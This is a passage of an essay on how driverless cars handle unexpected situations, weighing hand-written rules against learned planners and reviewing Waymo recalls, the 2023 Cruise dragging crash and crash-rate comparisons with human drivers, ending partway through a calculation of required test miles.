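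Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart saw a clear core surrounded by uncertainty, while Fuller insisted that a rule's words could never settle a case by themselves.

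The stalled truck example shows both problems. Suppose engineers allow the car to cross a solid line to pass an obstruction. A broken-down truck counts as an obstruction, but a queue at a red light doesn't. A delivery van whose driver has gone inside with a parcel might or might not count as one, and the same is true of a rubbish truck that moves on every few metres or a cyclist riding at walking pace.

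Engineers have to turn "obstruction" into an exact test for software to use, such as thirty seconds without movement and no queue ahead. The program then classifies every case, so it would count a van as an obstruction after thirty-one seconds even if the driver were walking back with the keys. A judge can recognize that such a case is borderline, but a planner running a fixed test pulls out to pass unless the engineers also gave it some measure of uncertainty.

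Hart, however, thought that plain cases recur constantly, and most driving consists of them, so his view still leaves rules a large role. Fuller's objection is harder to meet, but engineers can write down purposes as well as prohibitions. Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some Rule Breaking* describes this approach, in which the company encodes driving rules and the relationships among them so that a car can break a road rule when safety requires it. Aptiv adds that developers can use such a system in different countries without retraining it. The ranked rules of Censi and colleagues work in the same way. The approach works best where engineers can measure the purpose, which is fairly easy for preventing head-on collisions but much harder for leaving room round a funeral procession.

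Learned planners also have to decide what to do about the van. Their decisions will reflect what people did in similar scenes, which may be closer to what other drivers think reasonable. But there is no more reason to trust a network trained on few such scenes than to trust the thirty-second test.

### Driving as negotiation

Traffic law is only part of what governs behavior on a street. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Waymo employees, quotes a description with four layers: the laws of physics, legal rules, official advice, and social norms about what people tend to do. A planner that handles the first three perfectly can still annoy or confuse the people around it.

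In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) studied public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to see how the people inside and the drivers around them interpreted what the cars did. They treat a car's movement as a form of communication. When a car pulls up hard at a junction or rolls forward slightly, other drivers read meaning into it, whether or not anybody intended any.

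Drivers also use hand gestures, eye contact and flashing lights, but Nyholm and Smids (2018), in *Automated cars meet human drivers*, report that none of these signals worked between people and automated cars when they wrote. An automated car had to judge people by their speed, acceleration and position. People needed one set of expectations for human drivers and another for automated cars, which might keep waiting when a human driver would have gone.

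Even honking takes judgement. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Brooks describes the narrow one-way streets of his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a stopped vehicle blocks everyone behind it. A soft toot will usually move a driver who is texting, but a loud one may make a ride-hailing driver stay put out of spite. Honking at a parcel van is useless, though honking at a plumber can shame him into finding a parking space. Any honking is rude outside a home for the elderly, where someone may be helping a frail person out of a car. Brooks can usually tell these cases apart at a glance.

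Customs also vary from place to place. Around Boston, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, pedestrians generally expect a brief exchange with a driver, and without one they assume the driver hasn't seen them. In parts of New York, people avoid eye contact to force the other side to yield. A car that always yields will hit nobody, but it may wait a long time at a busy crossing.

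Rules can cover some of this negotiation. An engineer can program a car to creep forward at a junction, watch whether the other car slows, and go if it does. The other driver doesn't need to know why the car is creeping. The difficult part is deciding how far to creep, how much slowing counts as agreement, and how both should change between Boston and New York. Recordings of local driving contain a lot of information about these choices, so learning seems to have its clearest advantage over rules in negotiation.

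Nyholm and Smids suggest leaving some of these decisions to people. In one of their examples, a large branch lies in the car's lane on an otherwise empty road with a double line down the middle. They would have the human and the machine work together in at least some such situations. In a driverless car, that human has to be the remote assistant.

### New situations keep arriving

Brooks once reached the end of his one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only street he could legally take. His only legal option was to stop, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street instead. He writes that empty driverless cars in the same position would either get stuck at the junction or each have to decide to break the law. A police officer who came to clear them might direct several drivers in a few seconds, with a long and subtle series of gestures that Brooks was confident no neural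 network of the time could follow. Waymo has since applied a vision-language model to officers' hand signals, though interpreting one signal to one car is easier than following an officer who is directing several cars at once.

Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives the lighter example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. In a February 2026 article by Tech Brew, Olson compares the usual way of preparing for oddities to Pokémon, with engineers trying to collect every rare case so that the car will have seen whatever comes next. Olson says this works badly because there are so many rare cases. A sixteen-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little but can reason about new things.

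A car has few sensible responses beyond slowing down, stopping, steering round something, backing up, honking or asking for help, even though the situations it could meet may well be endless. The right response to the disco ball, and to most strange things on the pavement, is to drive past with care.

Brooks's closed street shows the limit of this reply. Going the wrong way down a one-way street is also a familiar manoeuvre, but to choose it a driver must understand that the closure will last, that no legal way out remains, and that a short illegal trip at low speed is better than blocking the junction. Engineers who had thought of the case could have written a rule for it, but Levy and Murnane think that writing new rules for a new problem is itself hard to reduce to rules. They give the example of a car mechanic. If a power seat fails because two electronic components interact in a way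 the factory didn't foresee, the diagnostic computer reports no fault, and the mechanic has to find the problem another way, perhaps by remembering a similar car.

Olson's complaint also applies to training. Most developers of learned planners collect rare cases to train on, but a network that handles only scenes resembling its data has the same problem with unfamiliar ones as a list of rules. So the argument from novelty favours machines that can reason about unfamiliar scenes, whichever method produces them.

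### Learning from human drivers

Much of the case against rules therefore amounts to a case against one way of making a planner, in which people write out the behaviour by hand. If drivers can't state what they know, engineers can record what they do and train a network to copy it. This is imitation learning, and its simplest version works like this:

1. Engineers record people driving. Each moment yields a pair: the scene as the sensors and the map showed it, and the path the driver took over the next few seconds.
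2. The network receives a scene and outputs a path. At first its output is close to random.
3. Software measures the error, for instance the average squared distance between the network's path and the driver's.
4. The software then adjusts each of the network's internal values slightly, in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a huge number of scenes.
5. Engineers put the network in control of a car, first in simulation and then on the road.

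Nobody has to say why the driver waited or went. During training, each scene came from a human driver who had kept the car in a sensible place, but once the network drives, its own output determines the next scene.

If the network steers half a degree too far to the right at 10 m/s, the car drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres a second and is 44 centimetres off its line after five seconds. Good drivers rarely let that happen, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back. The scene is now unlike the ones the network trained on, so its next error will probably be larger.

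A worst-case calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Let ε be the chance of a serious mistake at each decision while the scene looks familiar, and let T be the number of decisions. With ε = 0.0001 and ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600, and the expected number of mistakes is εT = 0.06. Now assume that one mistake leaves the car somewhere so strange that it gets every later decision wrong too. A mistake spoils all the decisions that remain, so the expected total is roughly

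ε × (600 + 599 + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2 = 18

This is 300 times as many. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but quadruples the second. Real planners do better than this because they recover from many small errors, but the calculation helps explain why a network can predict human paths very well and still leave the road, as happened in the tests by Dauner and colleagues.

The developer Woven by Toyota, then called Woven Planet, had a related problem with turns. Niendorf and Agon (2021), in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, report that their early models cut across the inner lane boundary and left the road. They suspected that the training data contained too few turns, and after they added more, the car stayed in the middle of its lane. They came to treat this as a general method of finding where the planner does badly, adding scenes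 of that kind and training again.

Motional tackles drift more directly. Hu describes closed-loop training, in which the network drives a simulated car over many steps and learns to recover from its own errors. A naive version takes more than ten times as much computing as training on single moments. Motional says it cut this by a factor of more than eight by spreading the work over many machines.

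### Rewards, single networks and reasoning in words

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy human decisions, whether good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the planner tries actions in simulation, gaining points for good results and losing them for bad ones, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The planner can discover manoeuvres that no human driver in the data performed.

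But people have to write the scoring, and Hu says that Motional uses explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Some invented figures for the stalled truck show how much depends on them. Suppose the car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress, and loses 2 for every second over the centre line and 1,000 for a collision. Over the next minute, waiting earns nothing. Passing costs 12 points for six seconds over the line and earns 40 for the 400 metres that follow, a gain of 28 before any collision. Training will therefore favour passing whenever

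28 − 1,000 × (chance of collision) > 0

which means whenever the chance is below 2.8%. That would be an appalling way to drive. To make the limit one in a million, the engineers would need a collision penalty of 28 million, and the simulator would have to represent one-in-a-million collisions accurately enough for the penalty to matter. So reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need to set priorities. Engineers no longer write the steps for passing a truck, but they do decide how much risk the trip is worth, and they may not notice that they have done so.

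End-to-end learning addresses the loss of information between stages by training perception, prediction and planning together. An error in the final path can then lead to adjustments in every stage, including how the system processes camera images. If flashing hazard lights help to predict that drivers will go round a truck, the network can learn to use them even though no engineer specified that hazard lights should be passed between stages. However, engineers may find it harder to tell which part of the system caused a mistake.

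Some newer models also reason in language before they act. Such a model might first write that the truck's hazard lights are on, its driver is standing in the road and the oncoming lane is empty, and then generate a path based partly on that text. Language models train on a vast amount of writing, including writing about things that rarely appear in driving data, such as fires and parades. Olson, who has a product to sell, made the plausible claim to Tech Brew that a planner able to reason about how people behave should need far less data than one that learns by rote.

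The text also seems to state reasons, which Polanyi thought people often couldn't do. These may not be the real reasons, because a model can produce a sensible explanation while its path depends on something else. Engineers can test this by altering the text and checking whether the path changes too.

### What the developers now build

Motional has moved away from hand-written planning even though it grew out of nuTonomy, where Censi and colleagues had put ranked rules into production code. Besides the rule conflicts mentioned earlier, Hu complains that a rule-based planner becomes brittle as it grows and is hard to extend to a new operational design domain. Each new city brings more exceptions, which may interfere with the old ones. With a learned planner, Motional hopes to add data instead of writing more exceptions.

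Motional also has to search its fleet's recordings for useful data. Laura Major, the company's chief executive, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of what the fleet records is useful, Tech Brew reports. The company built a system to do the searching.

Woven by Toyota gave similar reasons more than three years before Motional. Niendorf and Agon thought hand-written rules were limiting how fast the company could develop and expand, because engineers would have to write one for every conceivable event. But engineers don't need a rule for every event, since a ranking of outcomes covers events nobody listed. The complaint about engineering time is more convincing. Both companies were also promoting their new systems, and neither published an on-road comparison of its new system with the planner it gave up.

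Woven by Toyota still kept a thin rule-based layer to guarantee certain behaviour, such as stopping at least a set distance from a red light when the network would have stopped closer.

Most of the large developers use some version of this, though they disagree about how much to write down. Waymo has a separate layer that checks its learned driver. In January 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a set of driving models, simulation tools and data. Its driving model produces written reasoning along with a path, and in production cars Nvidia runs a conventional driving system in parallel as a safeguard. Tesla and the London company Wayve rely most heavily on a single network, and both present removing hand-written driving behaviour as an advantage.

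Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, divides the work among several learned components and requires the result to comply with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of blame that its researchers devised. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe models of this type as offering a mathematical guarantee against crashes if certain assumptions hold and every driver follows the model. Human drivers don't follow it, so the guarantee is weaker on real streets. The model can still stop a learned planner from following other cars too closely.

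### The reply from the rule-writers

A planner that copies people also copies their bad habits, and the fact that most drivers on a road do something is a poor reason to build it into a fleet. Nyholm and Smids describe human drivers as driving just well enough to get where they are going, which often means speeding, following too closely and bending rules. They discuss a proposal for "naughty software" that would break rules where many people do, and object that speeding raises risks beyond what the public has agreed to accept.

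Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish between what road users expect others to do and what they think others ought to do. A driver may expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign and still believe it should stop. Recordings show mainly what people do. To train a planner on what drivers ought to do, engineers have to remove the rolling stops from the data or penalise them, and for that they need a rule about stopping.

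This reply has a limit, because a filter that removes every violation from the recordings would also remove the examples of sensible improvisation. Going round a stalled truck and rolling through a stop sign both look like departures from the traffic code, so a person or a trained model has to judge which departures were justified. That brings back the disagreement between Hart and Fuller about what rules are for.

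Rule-writers also point out that a network's output comes without reasons, so an engineer can't look up the priority behind a mistake. The engineer can add examples and retrain the network, as Woven by Toyota did with turns, but can't easily be sure that the change fixed the cause or that nothing else got worse.

Learned planners can also fail in new situations, as the early benchmark scores showed. One reason to expect this is that their training data can leave out relevant cases. Levy and Murnane point out that a model for estimating mortgage risk can't take account of rejected applications if it was trained only on approved ones. Recordings of careful driving have a similar gap, because they contain very little about the situations that good drivers avoid.

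Models that reason in words are the most promising answer to this, because they can use knowledge from outside driving. But Olson's sixteen-year-old is an imperfect standard for them, because new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, even though they can reason about things they have never seen.

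## How driverless cars have handled unexpected situations on the road

The harm from poor improvisation depends on how often driverless cars meet situations they can't handle and what happens when they do. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, because it runs the largest driverless fleet in the US and has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars combine rules with learning, so a failure isn't evidence against either one unless someone traces the cause. Waymo's recall filings sometimes identify it.

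Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over situations that most human drivers handle without much trouble. Because the cars run much the same software, the number of cars in each recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet, not how many cars handled a situation badly.

| Filed | Cars covered | What some cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past school buses that were still stopped | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
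| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy still to come |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, completed on 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now, with a final remedy still to come |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed on 6 November |

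### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

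*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives two possible causes for the Bay Area entries. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is the kind of ranking error that the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues would make visible. For instance, a car might avoid a merging lorry by moving into a coned-off lane, where the danger is greater. The filing doesn't specify whether engineers wrote that priority or the planner learned it.

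The June update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

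California's regulator cited an incident in which three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. Rivers dates it to 5 November, but it may be the same event that is dated 9 November in the recall filing.

### The police traffic break

The incident that drew the most attention happened on 6 November on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo car reached the stopped line and began searching for a route around it. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the car edges towards a gap near the patrol cars and pauses. An officer then swerved into the gap, and the car returned to its place in the line. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

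On I-280, a driverless car was wrong to go round the stationary vehicles in front of it, because they had stopped on police orders. Going round would have been right behind a stalled truck, so the correct response depended on why the traffic had stopped. A planner that never passed anything would have behaved correctly on I-280, which is a point in favour of caution, but it would also have waited behind every broken-down truck.

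The officers were the ones who improvised. According to Potter, the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so nobody on the road could ask a remote assistant to hold the car back.

From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they had kept entering active construction zones after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May events. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that its fixes work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

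Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that the closed-lane recall still had no permanent remedy.

The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. The recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped, so this one presumably started moving again when it could no longer see the officer.

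Human drivers remember a traffic officer's instruction even after a bus hides the officer from view. Engineers could write a rule that makes a driverless car obey an officer's last signal until it detects a new one. But the officer might have finished and left, so the rule also needs a way to tell when the instruction has expired.

### School buses and a misplaced courtesy

The clearest account of a failure involves school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA, one car in Atlanta stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off on one of its sides and to the extended stop arm on the other.

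Waymo designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, when this feature had been in the software for some time, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way, which the feature had not caused before. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, lists 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

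Both instructions were sensible. A car should wait for a school bus and should also avoid obstructing one, and the fix gave waiting priority. The case gives some support to people who want explicit priorities, since engineers found the conflict and could state which instruction should take precedence. It also supports Hu's complaint that instructions interact in ways their writers didn't foresee, because the courtesy feature began to cause trouble even though nobody had changed it.

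It is hard to judge how bad the record was. The citations came over about seven weeks, from 25 September to 14 November, when Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. They covered about 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime.

Based on one-day counts by bus drivers, the US association of state school-transport directors estimates that human drivers illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times in a school year. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so this is about one illegal passing per 80,000 miles. The human and driverless figures aren't directly comparable, because police cite only some of the cars that pass a bus. Still, the fifteen-to-one gap suggests that human drivers would do worse in a fair comparison.

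Waymo's first update did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. By January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passings, some of them after the update (Education Week, 2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

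### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Koopman says that slowing down when uncertain is one of the habits that keep human drivers out of trouble. The car did this, but it had no threshold at which it would stop instead.

Waymo responded the same day by changing where its cars could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The freeway pause in November narrowed the operational design domain in the same way. It would be much harder to restrict a human taxi driver who handled floods badly. These restrictions also reduce the service, an effect that crash statistics don't measure.

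The filings suggest that, in several cases, the software already had a response to school buses, floodwater and freeway hazards, but prioritized the wrong response or stopped short of the right action. Press accounts tend to describe these events as gaps in the cars' instructions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) refers to situations that the cars "have no script to handle". The case of the hidden officer is closer to such a gap. The difference affects the remedy, because engineers can often correct a priority faster than they can add an ability the car lacks.

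### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says the cars stopped because they could not drive without working signals.

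Waymo, by contrast, said its cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute. There are 1,000 cars, and each moving car asks for help once every five minutes. If all of them were moving, they would make 200 requests a minute, more than the assistants can answer. Waiting cars pile up until 300 are standing still at any given moment, because the 700 still moving make 140 requests a minute.

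These numbers are invented, apart from the 70, which is close to a figure Waymo has given for its staff, but the mechanism is general. Remote assistance works well when odd situations arise independently, because few cars need help at the same moment. A power cut, an earthquake or a large parade leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same time. With human drivers, each additional car comes with another person who can judge what to do.

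### How often people help

Few figures exist on how often driverless cars request help in ordinary service. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and then Waymo's main rival, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2–4% of the time in complex city driving. The company told CNBC that a car requested help about once every four or five miles and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. Some of those requests were precautionary, and the car often resolved the problem before anyone answered.

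Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If every car is on the road and each assistant helps one car at a time, they can help at most about 2.3% of the cars at once. The real share is probably well below this, since assistants spend part of their time waiting. The limit would be higher with fewer cars on the road.

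Even 1% of driving time could contain most of the improvisation. A twenty-minute trip might include only twelve seconds in which somebody has to work out what a closed street or a waving stranger means. A low rate of human assistance therefore doesn't show that a car can manage alone.

Remote human assistants can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car then drove past while the bus was still loading, according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

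### The Cruise crash

The most serious known case of a driverless car's planned behaviour doing harm involved a Cruise robotaxi in central San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the next lane, in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, at a little under 20 mph, and stopped with her underneath.

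The next few seconds made the injuries worse. Cruise's recall filing and an analysis that the engineering firm Exponent carried out for the company describe roughly this sequence:

1. The car's software detected that a collision had happened.
2. It wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, and it lost track of where the woman was.
3. For a collision of that type, its programmed response was to pull out of traffic and stop there, which is a standard way of reaching a minimal risk condition.
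4. The car drove forward about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph and dragging her along.
5. It stopped for good when the software detected that its wheels were not turning normally.

One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

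Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in the lane may cause a second crash and hold up an ambulance. The engineers had specified the manoeuvre in advance, so they could predict it. It caused harm because the software chose it after misidentifying what had happened, and the procedure did not require the car to check that the road beneath it was clear.

Defenders of rules could reasonably reply that Cruise had the wrong rule, and that a better one would keep the car still after any contact with a person until someone had confirmed where that person was. Cruise's remedy, which covered 950 cars, moved toward this by making them stay put after more kinds of collision. But the engineers had evidently not thought enough about a pedestrian trapped under a stationary car. A human driver wouldn't need to have thought of it beforehand, because people ordinarily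 get out and look when they hear a thump and a scream.

A learned planner might not have done better. Recordings of normal driving contain almost no examples of what to do when a person is under the car, and a learned planner given the same wrong information about the collision might also have driven off. The failure began in the software that detected and interpreted the impact, so it is weaker evidence against rule-based planning than it seems.

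Human drivers don't compare well in this case, because the driver of the Nissan, who hit the woman first, left the scene.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the regulator believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven about five million driverless miles, so at that rate the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5. One crash isn't enough to show whether Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too low.

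### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record is very good. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in the article on the November recalls. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported the company's earlier claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

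Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind such comparisons in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven, and matched it to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and operating areas.

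The largest reduction compared with human driving was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell by a statistically significant amount, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

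Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

A count as small as two leaves considerable uncertainty. If crashes happen independently, an observed count of 2 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 26 gives:

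- best estimate: 1 − 2/26 ≈ 92% fewer claims
- low end: 1 − 7.2/26 ≈ 72% fewer
- high end: 1 − 0.24/26 ≈ 99% fewer

Even the low end is a large improvement. This calculation treats the 26 as exact, which it isn't, but a modest error in that figure would not change the conclusion.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that Waymo compares its new, well-maintained cars with all traffic, including old cars and drunk drivers. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models, and still found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. They did not exclude impaired drivers. This matters when asking whether the car drives better than a sober, attentive person, but less to a city, where some drivers are impaired.

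The benchmark also has to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, correcting for them multiplies the human rate by 1.5, so an 80% reduction after the correction would be only 70% before it. The choice of correction is debatable, but driverless cars have a lower crash rate in this example with or without it.

Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether they are better or worse than average drivers at avoiding fatal crashes. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average driving would lead to only two or three deaths over Waymo's 200 million miles. Koopman has long warned against treating a low rate of minor crashes as proof of a low death rate, since minor and fatal crashes can have different causes.

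These studies measure how cars behave once danger appears, and may miss how well the cars anticipate it. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the child came out from behind one of those vehicles. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison seems to assume the human would have approached at the same speed, but a careful driver who saw the double-parked cars and the crossing guard might already have been going more slowly.

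The crash studies and the 2026 recalls also concern different driving conditions. Kusano and colleagues used miles driven up to January 2025, before Waymo began carrying the public on freeways. Their results therefore can't show how safely Waymo's cars handle freeway construction zones, where the worst run of failures happened.

### Why both records can be true

The recalls are consistent with the low crash rates, because even a low rate produces many crashes over enough miles. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis had 0.8, a reduction of 80%, then over 200 million miles the humans would have 800 crashes and the robotaxis 160.

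The filings and press reports list 24 occasions in 2026 on which a Waymo car entered a closed freeway lane or construction zone. If every one of them had injured somebody, the robotaxis' total would have risen from 160 to 184, and the reduction would have fallen only from 80% to 77%. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn entries, so they don't appear in the injury statistics.

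Average crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving. Driverless cars never get drunk or look at a phone, and their sensors cover every direction, so they avoid many rear-end and intersection crashes. They avoid so many that they can be much worse than a person at interpreting a road closure and still have a far lower crash rate overall.

For the same reason, the average is a poor guide to whether the failures are tolerable. A car that enters a construction zone may pass within a few feet of people who believe the road is closed. If one entry in a hundred killed a worker (an invented but not absurd figure), the 24 entries would be expected to cause 0.24 deaths. That is about a tenth of the deaths average human driving would cause over the fleet's 200 million miles, yet the 24 entries together lasted perhaps an hour. California's regulator had good reason to act before anybody was hurt.

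The filings don't give Waymo's freeway mileage, so they can't be used to calculate how often its cars entered work zones per mile, or to compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. People also drive into work zones, often enough to kill road workers every year, but those entries don't appear in recall filings because no company has to file a recall for them.

Crash rates also omit harm that involves no crash. Potter mentions a passenger who was stuck behind a cluster of Waymo cars for 50 minutes. A car that waits behind a stalled truck, or queues for remote help at a dark intersection, may have no crashes on its record but still delay everyone behind it, including fire engines. Such delays are probably the greatest harm caused by a lack of improvisation, but nobody publishes blocked minutes per million miles, so driverless cars can't be compared with human drivers on this measure.

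Fleet failures also occur in clusters. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made similar mistakes on the same day in May because they shared software. A company can correct all its cars with one update, though the first updates for school buses and closed freeway lanes weren't enough.

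## Whether constrained behaviour is easier to test

Any company would rather find out that an update is inadequate before installing it across its fleet, and many engineers think it has a better chance of doing so if explicit rules limit what the car may do. Their argument goes like this:

1. A maker has to show that a driverless car is safe before releasing it.
2. Test miles on the road can't show this on their own.
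3. If explicit rules limit the car's behaviour, engineers can check the behaviour against the rules.
4. So a car with limited behaviour is easier to certify than one that improvises.

The demand for proof before release is partly a judgement about values. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a utilitarian case for releasing driverless cars early, even if they kill more people at first, because a much safer technology would arrive sooner. They object that early release puts today's road users in more danger for a benefit that may not come. Companies generally accept the demand for proof, at least in public. Waymo, for example, puts its driving system through a formal safety review before using it on public roads. It is much less clear what evidence such a review should use.

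### How many miles would be enough

The obvious evidence is a very long drive without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out how long the drive would have to be. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous, and let R be its chance of getting through any one mile without a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109. If the miles are independent, its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than this, n has to be large enough that a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

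Rⁿ = 0.05

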